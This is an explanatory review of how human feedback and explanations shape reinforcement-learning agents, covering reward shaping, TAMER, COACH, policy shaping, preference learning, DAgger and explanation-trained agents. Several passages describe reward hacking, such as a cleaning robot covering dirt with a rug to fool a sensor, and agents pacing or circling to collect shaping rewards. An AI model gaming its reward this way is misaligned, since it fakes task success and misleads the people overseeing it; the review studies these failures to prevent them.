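# Human feedback and explanation in reinforcement learning: effects on robustness, trust and understanding

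## What human feedback and explanation are in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. In the basic version, nobody intervenes once training has begun. In practice, people often rate what the agent did, choose between two of its attempts, take over the controls, or say why an action was wrong. The agent learns from this feedback alongside the reward or in place of it. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT partly in this way. Systems can also show people why an agent acts as it does. Researchers study communication in both directions, hoping to make agents fail less often and help people know when to rely on them.

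### A cleaning robot on a grid

The toy world in Osei's (2026) *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* is small enough to illustrate the basic terms of reinforcement learning. A cleaning robot moves about a room of five by five cells, four of which have dirt on them and one of which holds a disposal bin. The *state* is the situation at a given moment: what each cell contains, where the robot stands and whether it is carrying dirt. The robot has six *actions*. It can move in any of the four compass directions, "vacuum", which picks up dirt or, at the bin, empties the load, and "cover", which lays a rug over the dirt. The *reward* could be 1 for each load that reaches the bin and 0 for everything else. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

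Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, say 0.9, for each step of delay. If a robot carrying the last load is on the bin, emptying the load is worth 1. From one cell away, stepping onto the bin is worth 0.9 because the reward comes one step later, and from two cells away, the right step is worth 0.81. These numbers are *Q-values*. A Q-value is the total discounted future reward that the agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and follows its policy afterwards. From one cell away, a step in the wrong direction has a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73.

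The *advantage* of an action measures how much better or worse it is than what the policy would normally do. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the expected reward from state s if the agent follows its policy. For a robot that already takes the shortest route, the wrong step has an advantage of 0.73 − 0.90 = −0.17 and the right step has an advantage of zero. As it learns, the agent looks for actions with a positive advantage, which are better than what its current policy would do.

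The agent starts out not knowing these values. In Q-learning, one of the standard methods, it adjusts its estimate after every step towards the reward it just received plus 0.9 times the best Q-value available in the next state. Murphy traces this on a strip of three cells with a goal at one end. After the first success, the agent has a value only for the final step. The next run passes 0.9 back to the step before, and the run after that passes 0.81 back to the step before that. Because values spread backwards from the reward, the agent has to find the reward by chance before it can learn anything. Designers therefore have it pick a random action some of the time, which is called exploration.

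### Why training involves people

A reward for each delivered load is easy to program in a simulation, where the program can check whether a delivery happened. A real robot would more likely depend on a cheap sensor. The sensor in Osei's room counts the cells where it detects no dirt. Covering dirt with a rug raises that count as much as cleaning it up, and so does vacuuming up dirt without ever taking it to the bin. At the end of a run, the robot's gain on the sensor therefore exceeds its true score by exactly the number of loads covered or still on board. A designer who knows about both tricks can add a penalty for them, but nobody has a complete list of the tricks possible in a house full of furniture.

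Reward hacking, also called specification gaming, occurs when an agent finds an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which a bug or gap in the environment lets the agent bypass the task, but describes the border between them as fuzzy. Human judgement is one remedy, which the survey *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* presents as particularly useful where a reward function is hard or impossible to define.

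Slow exploration is another reason. Suppose the robot is on a dirty cell, three cells from the bin in a straight line. Covering the dirt with the rug takes one action, so an agent choosing at random among six actions has a one in six chance of doing it on the first try. Vacuuming up the dirt and emptying it into the bin takes five actions in the right order (vacuum, three moves, vacuum), and the chance of choosing all five at random is 1 in 7,776. The agent could also reach the bin by a longer route, but it will usually have covered the dirt well before then. A person who knows the route can demonstrate it.

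An agent can learn the wrong rule even with a sound reward and plenty of exploration. Suppose the bin stands in the north-east corner throughout training. The rule "when carrying, go north-east" then earns exactly as much reward as "when carrying, go to the bin", so the agent's experience gives it no reason to prefer the second rule. The first rule is a *shortcut*, a rule that relies on a feature that predicts reward in training but is incidental to the task, so it fails when conditions change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut in the video game Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, and agents learn to infer the ball's height from the position of the opponent's paddle.

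Language models that use tools can also learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that run a web search for a mathematics question because the question contains a formatting tag. Such an agent may ignore the search results and still answer correctly, so its score may not reveal the shortcut.

### From person to agent

Suppose now that a person watches the robot lay its rug. The person can respond in several ways, and the robot can learn quite different things from each.

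*Evaluative feedback* takes the least effort to give. The person presses "bad", which lowers the rating of that action in that state. The press doesn't show what the robot should have done instead, or even what it did wrong, since the person might object to the rug or might have wanted another cell cleaned first. It is also unclear whether "good" corresponds to a Q-value, meaning that the action leads to a lot of reward in total, or to an advantage, meaning only that the action is better than what the agent usually does.

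In a *preference comparison*, a person watches two recordings and picks the better one. Suppose the robot covers two patches of dirt in one recording, and in the other it delivers one load and leaves the second patch alone. The sensor scores the first recording higher. A person who picks the second gives evidence against the sensor without having to work out how bad covering dirt is or at which step things went wrong. The agent has to work that out from many such choices. Comparisons also suit people who could not do the task themselves, as *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) points out. They have become so common that people often treat "reinforcement learning from human feedback" as a synonym for learning from preferences, according to *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2025).

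In a *demonstration*, a person performs the task, for example by vacuuming, making three moves and vacuuming again. This shows the agent the whole sequence of actions, which random exploration rarely finds. Osei added twenty demonstration runs to the training data for this reason, although they came from a program (a *scripted teacher*) rather than a person. But a demonstration lacks contrast. It contains no rug, so it can't rule the rug out, and if the bin is in the corner, it fits both the corner rule and the bin rule.

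A *correction* shows the agent a better action than its own, in a state it actually reached. For example, as the robot is about to lay the rug, the person takes the controls, vacuums up the dirt and drives to the bin, or makes the same change afterwards on a recording. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) also uses the timing of the correction. If the person let the robot act for twenty steps and intervened at the twenty-first, the behaviour just before the takeover was presumably worse than the earlier behaviour. It is uncertain how best to turn that assumption into comparisons, and the paper tests more than one hypothesis. Corrections require the person to do better than the agent at that moment, which even experts cannot always manage. When they can't, they can instead mark the stretch as bad so that training leaves it out.

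The last channel is *explanation to the agent*, information about why an action is right or wrong. The person might say that a rug hides dirt without removing it, or might circle the bin on the robot's camera image to show what matters for the decision. An image marked this way is a *saliency map*. Metz and colleagues call such input descriptive feedback. In their account, the other channels mostly concern particular pieces of behaviour, while a description concerns features, such as rugs and bins, wherever they appear. A description can therefore cover situations the agent has never met, and it can separate the bin rule from the corner rule without anyone moving the bin. Unlike a button press, which is already a number, a sentence needs another model to convert it into something the learning algorithm can use, and that model can make mistakes.

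*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) follows earlier work in treating several of these feedback channels as choices between options, with people more likely to choose the option that has the higher reward. A demonstration is a choice of one route over every other route the robot might have taken, and a correction is a choice of a different route over the one it did take.

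### From agent to person

An *explanation from the agent* is information shown to a person about why the agent acts as it does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of steps, or a single action. The cleaning robot's whole policy might be summarized as two rules, "if carrying, head for the bin; otherwise head for the nearest dirt". An explanation of a sequence might identify the step that decided how a run ended. For a single action, the screen could show the Q-values 0.90 and 0.73 next to the two directions, or a saliency map computed from the agent, highlighting the cells that most influenced its choice.

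Metz and colleagues note a tension between an explanation's fidelity and its comprehensibility. A printout of every number in the agent's neural network is faithful, but nobody could understand the agent by reading it. The two rules are easy to read but may be wrong in the states where the robot misbehaves.

Feedback and explanation can also form a loop. If someone learns from an explanation that the robot steers by the corner, they know to move the bin and correct what the robot does next.

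### Robustness, trust and understanding

*Robustness* means that performance holds up, but the term is vague unless one specifies against what. In one sense, it means that performance holds up when conditions change. An experimenter can test this by moving the bin and counting deliveries, but a lower count does not prove that the agent used a shortcut, because the new layout might just be harder. Blüml and colleagues avoid this problem by making games easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stands still whenever the ball approaches the agent. This should not make a human player do worse, so an agent that plays worse was relying on the paddle. Yang and colleagues instead ask the same question with and without the tag and measure the difference in how often the agent calls the tool.

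Robustness to the agent's own mistakes is a separate property. If an agent is trained only on flawless demonstrations, its training data doesn't include the states that follow a mistake, so one mistake can lead to another. To measure this kind of robustness, experimenters push the robot off course, or wait for it to make a mistake on its own, and record how often it recovers.

Robustness can also mean how well an agent learns from faulty feedback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes human feedback as potentially noisy, inconsistent or dependent on context. A common test flips a known share of a scripted teacher's answers and measures how performance falls as that share grows. Random flips do less harm than consistent errors because they partly cancel out. If a teacher consistently mistakes a rug for a clean floor, more of the same feedback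 will not help.

*Trust* is a belief, usually measured by questionnaire. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites the most widely accepted definition, from Lee and See: a person's attitude that an agent will help them achieve their goals. *Reliance* is behaviour, which researchers measure by counting how often people hand a task to the agent or follow its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have a low opinion of a system and still have to use it. Confusingly, some of the literature calls reliance "demonstrated trust".

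A high figure for either does not show that people can tell good advice from bad. If a robot actually cleans eight rooms out of ten and only lays rugs in the other two, a person who hands over all ten makes the right call eight times without judging any of them. Raees and Papangelis therefore separate *over-reliance*, accepting the agent's wrong advice, from *under-reliance*, rejecting its right advice. In most of the 22 studies they review, people decide on their own, see the advice, and then revise their decision if they wish. Without that initial decision, a researcher cannot distinguish someone who changed their mind because of good advice from someone who already agreed with it.

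*Calibrated trust* is high when the agent is good and low when it is bad. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) is stricter, requiring that the system's trustworthiness cause the trust. The usual experiment therefore varies how good the agent is and tests whether people's reliance changes with it.

*Understanding*, in a person, is an ability that can be tested. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) illustrate possible tests with an agent that plays a soldier guarding farmers from skeletons on a grid. Participants can predict the soldier's next action, pick its goal from a list, or name a change to the scene that would make it act differently. All of these tests have weaknesses. For example, next actions may be easy to guess, and an explanation that mentions the next action gives away the answer,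 so Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition with no explanation as a baseline. Other tests ask people to diagnose a faulty agent or use its ideas in their own play.

Asking people whether they understood an agent measures whether they feel informed, which can differ greatly from whether they can predict what it will do. In Pong, saliency maps of the agents that follow the opponent's paddle highlight the ball and both paddles, and Blüml and colleagues warn that this misleads viewers into thinking that the agent attends to everything relevant. Such a viewer could sincerely report understanding the agent but would mispredict it as soon as the opponent stood still. For the agent itself, understanding means using the task's real structure in new cases, and the test is again the moved bin.

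Study designs differ in which of these things they can examine. Theoretical work derives what an agent would learn from a teacher who behaves as assumed, though real teachers may not. Simulations with scripted teachers can easily isolate one factor, but they cannot establish that people would give the same feedback, so *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) adds a user study to its simulations. Robot trials involve real people and hardware, usually few of each. Teaching experiments can show whether an agent that explains itself gets better feedback. Comprehension tests can show whether observers can predict an agent's behavior, but not whether they would use the agent well. Trust experiments can compare users' trust ratings with how much they rely on the agent. They can also test whether users notice if their own feedback improved the policy, a question that *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025)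 finds comparatively neglected. Teamwork experiments yield a joint score, which does not by itself show what raised or lowered it. Studies of skilled players can show people learning an idea from an agent, but only in a handful of experts. Observational studies of deployed language models cover far more feedback than a laboratory could collect, mostly without a control group.

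## What theory says feedback can and cannot teach

The simplest way to use a person's feedback is to turn each "good" into a positive number, add it to the task reward, and have the agent maximize the sum. Nobody designed that sum as a goal, so this can go wrong even when each piece of feedback is sensible.

### Human reward on top of task reward

An agent starts in a corridor, four steps from a goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 5 and ends the run. To help, a trainer adds a reward of 1 for each step forward and nothing for a step back. The discount factor is 0.95. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 × (1 + 5), or about 8.0. An agent that steps forward and back forever collects 1 on every other step, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.95²), or about 10.3. So the agent paces and never reaches the goal. Without the trainer's rewards, the total would be 4.3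 for walking to the goal and 0 for pacing.

This happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. They reported that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

Subtracting 1 from the agent's reward for each step back almost solves the problem. Pacing then earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 per round trip, because the penalty comes one step after the reward and is discounted slightly. That adds up to about 0.5, which is too little to make this agent pace, but pacing still earns a reward without any progress.

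Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact repair, *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is then

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. In the corridor, let the potential be 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the first four positions, and 0 at the goal. A step forward from the start now pays 0.95 and the step back costs 1, which comes to 0.95 − 0.95 × 1 = 0 after discounting. On the way to the goal, the first three steps pay 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, and the last one costs 3. These also cancel exactly. Walking to the goal is worth 4.3 again and pacing is worth nothing.

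The cancellation works for any route. The agent receives each potential on arriving in a state and gives it back on leaving, so only the potentials at the two ends of the route remain, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. The starting potential is the same for every policy, so only the final potential can change which policy is best. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore requires a potential of zero in every state that ends a run. Suppose the designer left a potential of 6 on a second exit that is one step from the start and gives no reward. Leaving through it would earn 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, more than the goal is worth. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, no other kind of bonus for moving between states is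 guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

That guarantee limits what a trainer can teach. For Q-learning with a table of values, Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Wiewiora that shaping is equivalent to starting the agent's Q-values at Φ instead of zero, so the potential only gives the agent a head start. If the task reward is the dirt sensor in Osei's gridworld, which counts a covered patch as clean, then laying rugs is still the best policy after shaping. A trainer who objects to rugs needs a bonus that changes the best policy, and the guarantee does not cover such a bonus.

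Button presses also don't naturally take this form, because people use them to judge actions, while a potential is assigned to a state. Researchers have tried to convert arbitrary advice into potentials, but according to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. Their solution is to gradually reduce the advice to zero by the end of training.

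In two experiments reported in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), most people gave feedback that added up to a reward for going in circles. In the first, 39 people trained virtual dogs to reach a house by a path while keeping out of the garden. They rated single steps on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, coded from −1 to +1. The researchers then added up each person's ratings around a six-step circuit that leads up the path and back through the garden to the start. The total was positive for 36 of the 39, on average 1.20. In the second experiment, 37 people each trained one dog over eight simulated days. They praised the dog less as it improved, but 24 of them still gave the circuit a positive total.

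In the first experiment, 17 trainers gave feedback much like that in the corridor example. They tended to praise a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house, so a dog that wanted treats could have walked up and down the path indefinitely. Only one participant gave feedback suited to a learner that maximizes reward. Most people seem to use praise to comment on what the dog just did, and the next two methods are designed to interpret it that way.

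### Predicting the trainer

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, in which the agent learns without the task reward. The agent fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s, and in each state it takes the action with the highest prediction. It moves its prediction towards each response the trainer gives, but changes nothing when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may have looked away or left satisfied.

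In the corridor, the model learns to predict feedback of 1 for a step forward and 0 for a step back, so the agent walks to the goal. The agent has no loop to exploit because it never adds up future feedback. Ignoring the future would be a serious defect in an ordinary reinforcement learner, but Knox and Stone argue that it is right here because the trainer considers the long-term effects before pressing the button.

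An agent that learns only from a trainer's judgement can learn quickly, but it inherits the limits of that judgement. In Knox and Stone's comparison, nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris. By the third game, these agents cleared about 66 lines on average, while the other learning methods cleared five or fewer. The best of the other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any further.

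The method also depends on the trainer thinking ahead. If the trainer gives a reward of 5 at the goal and nothing before it, TAMER learns no preference for any of the first three steps. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) reports this weakness in a simulated ten-by-ten grid, where TAMER did poorly with an ordinary reward as feedback, while Q-learning did well.

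### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER also assumes that the trainer's response to an action stays roughly the same as the agent improves. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with another virtual dog, which had to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. For two runs, participants watched a dog that was bad (it crossed the forbidden cells), alright (it took a detour) or good (it took the shortest permitted route). In the third run, every dog took the detour. The researchers compared the feedback on the first step of that run, on a scale from −50 to 50.

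| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the same step in the third run |
|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 |
| Alright | −18.3 |
| Good | −10.8 |

The same step received a positive or negative rating depending on the dog's history. A model that predicts feedback from the state and action alone cannot represent this.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles an advantage, the value of an action relative to the agent's current policy. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3. The middle action deserves praise while the agent always picks the worst, because its advantage is 2 − 1 = +1, but it deserves a scolding once the agent always picks the best, because its advantage is then 2 − 3 = −1. The best action's advantage falls to zero as the agent adopts it, which would explain why trainers gradually praise a well-behaved dog less.

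The figures do not fit this account perfectly. When a dog that always takes the detour takes it again, its advantage is about zero, yet people rated it −18.3. That is lower than the rating for the good dog that had got worse, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Perhaps people compare the dog partly with its past behaviour and partly with the route they want.

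Their algorithm, COACH, can tolerate some of that. After each response, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction that makes the action more likely, scaling the step by the feedback divided by the action's current probability. The division stops actions from gaining merely because they are common. If the feedback equals the Q-value minus any quantity that is the same for every action in that state, the updates on average move the policy towards more reward, and it converges to a local optimum, which no small change improves. A stricter standard is therefore harmless if the trainer applies it equally to every action in a state. The trainer also has to know roughly what the agent's current policy is, which people can only infer by watching. They seem able to do so in simple cases. In Ho and colleagues' second experiment, people's ratings of the dog's ability had an average correlation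 of 0.93 with how well it was set to behave.

The two readings of feedback can lead to very different behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues used many rapid rewards to train a TAMER robot to stay still near a ball, and then to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still and the trainer rewarded it once, but it then drove off. TAMER had treated the single reward as a measurement of how good staying was. Because the reward was lower than expected, TAMER reduced its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any positive feedback makes the robot more likely to repeat the action it follows. COACH also learned all five behaviours the researchers tried on the robot, each in under two minutes, although the trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how the algorithm worked.

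### Feedback as evidence about the right action

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, take "right" and "wrong" as evidence about which action is best, with no size attached. The crucial quantity is the trainer's consistency C, the probability that a label is correct. If an action has Δ more "right" than "wrong" labels, the probability that it is optimal is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

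With Δ = 3 and C = 0.8, this probability is 0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008), or 0.985. With C = 0.6 it is 0.77. Each extra "right" multiplies the odds by C / (1 − C), which is 4 when C = 0.8 and 1.5 when C = 0.6. At C = 0.5 the labels are random, so they don't change the odds.

The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those it has estimated from its own experience of the task reward. Suppose it has two actions and gives the first a 30% chance of being better. If that action has received three more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, and the other has received no labels, the figure rises to 96% when C is 0.8 but only to 59% when C is 0.6. The labels cannot create a loop because they are never added to the reward.

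With a scripted teacher that labelled every action correctly, Griffith and colleagues' policy-shaping agent scored 0.77 in a small version of Pac-Man, on a scale where 0 is learning without a teacher and 1 is the best possible. Adding the labels to the reward instead scored 0.54. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping scored 0.13 in Pac-Man and adding the labels to the reward scored 0.17, though policy shaping still did better in Frogger. The formula assumes that C is known and that the teacher's mistakes are independent. But a person who has misunderstood the task repeats the same mistake, and the formula wrongly counts each repetition as new evidence.

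C is rarely known. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate it for each trainer during learning. In their Pac-Man simulation, the estimates for all eight scripted trainers converged to the true values, which were between 0.2 and 0.9. A trainer with a C of 0.2 was as useful as one with 0.8, because the agent learned to do the opposite of that trainer's advice. Fixing C at 0.8 for every trainer severely harmed learning when the true value was very different.

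The labels alone could not have revealed which trainers were contrary, because with two actions, swapping every "right" with "wrong" and replacing C with 1 − C leaves the formula's fit to the data unchanged. Yamagata and colleagues' method identifies them by comparing the labels with what the agent has learned from the task reward, which works only if that reward is sound. Given the dirt sensor, the same method would give a low reliability rating to a trainer who condemns rugs, and the agent might learn to do the opposite of what that trainer advises. The paper does suggest that a manager who sees a low estimate should check the reward as well as the trainer.

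### Comparing two recordings

Preference comparisons need a rule connecting choices to rewards. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry* formula, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If recordings A and B have total rewards R(A) and R(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Learning uses the formula in reverse to infer the gap from people's choices. If they prefer one delivered load to two covered patches nine times out of ten, the formula implies a gap of the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The agent adjusts a reward model until its totals make the observed choices as probable as possible, then learns from that model by ordinary reinforcement learning.

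People who see the corridor agent pacing in one recording and reaching the goal in the other will choose the second, so the model has to score pacing lower. But the formula uses only the difference between the two totals. If every recording lasts ten steps, a model that adds 1 to the reward of every step fits the choices equally well, because both totals rise by 10. In the corridor, where reaching the goal ends the run, that extra 1 makes walking to the goal worth 8.0 and staying out forever worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. The agent again has a reason not to reach the goal, although this time no trainer rewarded it for delaying. Comparing recordings of different lengths, or fixing the reward at zero for some known state, removes the ambiguity.

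### Corrections on the learner's own states

Demonstrations and corrections give the agent the right action, so it can learn by copying. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the teacher's action in each state of a demonstration. One of its major drawbacks is compounding error, in which one mistake leads to another (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021, *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*).

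Suppose the copy makes a mistake on average once in a thousand steps while it is on the teacher's route, and never returns to the route after a mistake. In a task of 100 steps, it spends 4.9 steps off the route on average. In a task of 200 steps, it spends 18.8, nearly four times as many, because the longer task has twice as many steps where the first mistake can happen and, on average, twice as many steps remaining after it. In general, if ε is the error rate on the teacher's states and T is the length of the task, the average number of steps off the route can grow as εT².

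In DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the agent acts, the teacher supplies the right action for the states the agent visited, the agent retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats. Now ε is the error rate on the agent's own states, including those that follow a mistake. An agent with an error rate of one in a thousand makes on average 0.1 mistakes in 100 steps and 0.2 in 200. If each mistake adds at most u to the total penalty for the task, the extra penalty is at most about uεT, which grows linearly with the task's length T.

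*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced the algorithm with a proof that depends on several conditions:

- The teacher can give the right action in any state the agent reaches, however odd.
- The agent's model is flexible enough to fit all of those answers with a small error.
- Mistakes are recoverable, so that u stays small. If one wrong step sends the robot down the stairs, u is as large as the rest of the task and the quadratic growth returns.
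- The agent learns from the accumulated data in such a way that its average performance over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight (the "no regret" of the title), and it has enough rounds to do so.

The first condition is the hardest for people to meet. In DAgger, a person must give the right action while the agent is in control, without feeling the effect of the steering. Letting the person take over is more natural, but the data after the takeover again come from states the person reaches. Live corrections also contain errors, which some of the robot trials measured.

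### What a demonstration leaves open

Instead of copying the teacher's actions, an agent can try to infer the reward the teacher was pursuing and use it to work out what to do in new states. But even a sincere teacher's demonstration can lack the information the agent needs.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes sometimes close to a laptop and sometimes far from it. The robot cannot tell whether the distance to the laptop did not matter or the person was too busy to control it.

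The argument is short. Let φᵢ be the amount of feature i in a movement, such as closeness to the laptop, and θᵢ the weight it has in the person's true reward. Let βᵢ measure how consistently the person attends to that feature while demonstrating. The model assumes that people choose a movement with a probability proportional to

exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

Attention βᵢ and weight θᵢ appear only as a product. If βᵢ is zero, the whole term disappears and every value of θᵢ predicts the same demonstrations. More demonstrations given with the same inattention would not help tell these values apart. Partial attention also creates ambiguity, since a weight of 2 with half attention looks the same as a weight of 1 with full attention.

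Some ambiguity about the reward does no harm. Two rewards that differ only by potential-based shaping have the same best policies, so demonstrations of those policies cannot distinguish them, and the agent loses nothing by picking the wrong one. In the laptop example, the ambiguity matters because the two explanations lead to different behaviour. More demonstrations help only if something changes what the person pays attention to. The paper's method is therefore to look for features that vary widely between demonstrations, name them to the person, and ask for new demonstrations with those features in mind. A user study with a real robot arm, described with the teaching experiments, tests whether this works.

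### Naming the relevant feature

A person can also tell the agent what matters instead of demonstrating it, which should reduce the number of labels the agent needs. Suppose that one of 1,000 features decides whether an action is right. A "right" or "wrong" label can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates, so the agent needs about ten labels even if somebody picks the examples perfectly. With worse examples, it may need many more. If a bin is always in the same corner, the agent cannot learn from any number of labels that the bin matters rather than the corner, so a person has to tell it.

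Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*. Their learner classifies an example and justifies its answer by pointing to an earlier example of the same class. When the answer is wrong, the teacher gives the correct class and names a feature that distinguishes the two examples. The number of mistakes the learner can make depends on the complexity of the true rule, not on the number of features, which can be infinite. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020) extended the result to teachers who sometimes make mistakes, again with bounds that do not grow with the number of features.

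These theorems are about classification, where one answer does not affect the next example. An agent that knows the bin matters still has to learn how to get there, and it needs a way to recognize a bin in its camera image. So the theory gives good reason to expect explanations to protect against shortcuts, but it does not predict how much faster they will make a reinforcement-learning agent learn.

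### Faulty and conflicting teachers

Most of these results assume a teacher who is right, or wrong in a known way. Even random mistakes, which partly cancel out, distort what the agent learns. Suppose a fifth of all preference choices are flipped by accident. A preference that 90% of people would have expressed then appears at 74%, and one that 99% would have expressed appears at 79%. The majority still favours the better recording, as it would at any flip rate below one half, but the estimated reward gaps between recordings are less accurate. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the stronger preference should correspond to a reward gap about 2.1 times that of the weaker one, but after the flips the ratio appears to be only 1.3. An agent that has to trade one feature against another will weigh them wrongly unless the designer knows the flip rate and corrects for it.

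When people's choices are pooled, disagreement can look the same as a weak shared preference. If 60% of people always choose recording A and 40% always choose B, the formula gives a gap of 0.4, the same as if everyone slightly preferred A. An agent trained on the pooled choices does what the majority wants and has no record that a large minority disagreed. Tracking who made each choice would reveal the split, but it would not settle whose preference the agent should follow.

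Errors do the most damage when they are concentrated on one issue, because a small number can then hide what people prefer. Suppose a tenth of the comparisons set a rug against a clean floor, and errors corrupt 5% of the whole data set, all of it in these comparisons. If people always prefer a clean floor, half of their answers about rugs are reversed, and the choices split evenly. The data would look the same if people always preferred the rug. No algorithm can do better than guess between the two without information from elsewhere, such as a trusted set of answers or a teacher who explains what a rug does.

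Teachers may also misreport on purpose, to pull a shared system towards their own preferences. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proved that a single such person can push existing methods arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group. They also proved that any method that makes honesty the best strategy must, in the worst case, perform k times worse than the best policy, where k is the number of people giving feedback. They propose a method based on medians that leaves people little to gain from lying and approaches the best policy as people and data are added, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough.

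## Simulation experiments: explanations as a training signal

Simulations can measure how much explanations help an agent that learns by trial and error, which the theory of feature feedback does not settle. Researchers train one agent with explanations and another without, then change the environment and compare what the two agents do. In most of these experiments a program produces the explanations, so they are always correct and no person has to write them.

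### Describing the odd one out

In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) trained agents to find the odd one out among four objects. In the two-dimensional version, the objects vary in colour, shape, texture and position in the room (for example, in a corner or against a wall). One object is unique in one of these respects, such as being the only green one. In every other respect the objects come in pairs, such as two triangles and two pentagons. The agent must look at all four objects, because a triangle whose partner it has missed would also seem unique. It earns a reward of 1 for walking onto the odd object and 0 for any other. In the three-dimensional version, size replaces shape, and the agent has a limited view, so it often has to compare objects from memory.

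During training, a program supplied two kinds of sentence. The first described an object when the agent was next to it, for example "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". The second came after the agent's choice and explained why the choice was right or wrong, for example "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped".

The agent had to generate these sentences rather than receive them as input, and training adjusted its neural network to make the program's words more probable. The parts of the network that generate sentences and choose actions share an internal representation of the room. This representation has to include texture for the agent to generate "horizontal-striped" correctly. The agent can then also use texture to choose an object, although it doesn't have to. The researchers tested all agents without explanations.

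| Task | Success with explanations | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, two-dimensional | 91.3% | 61.9% |
| Odd one out, three-dimensional | 92.7% | 29.5% |
| Experiments with a wand, easy | 96.9% | 24.0% |
| Experiments with a wand, hard | 90.5% | 24.6% |

Without explanations, the agents learned almost nothing in three of the four tasks, judged against the 25% success rate of picking one of four objects at random. In the two-dimensional task, they learned to use position, the easiest feature, and partly colour, but hardly shape or texture. When the researchers made a version in which only position and colour mattered, agents without explanations learned as fast as agents with them. The explanations helped with features that the agents would otherwise have neglected.

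Perhaps any additional training signal would have had the same effect. Several control experiments count against this:

- All agents in the two-dimensional task also learned to reconstruct the whole image, which contains far more information than a sentence, and those without explanations still did poorly.
- Sentences drawn at random from all possible rooms had no benefit.
- True sentences about the right room, given at moments unrelated to what the agent was doing, led to much slower learning in the basic task and to none in the wand task.
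- Extra lessons in which the agent had to find, say, the red object did not help it to find the odd one out.

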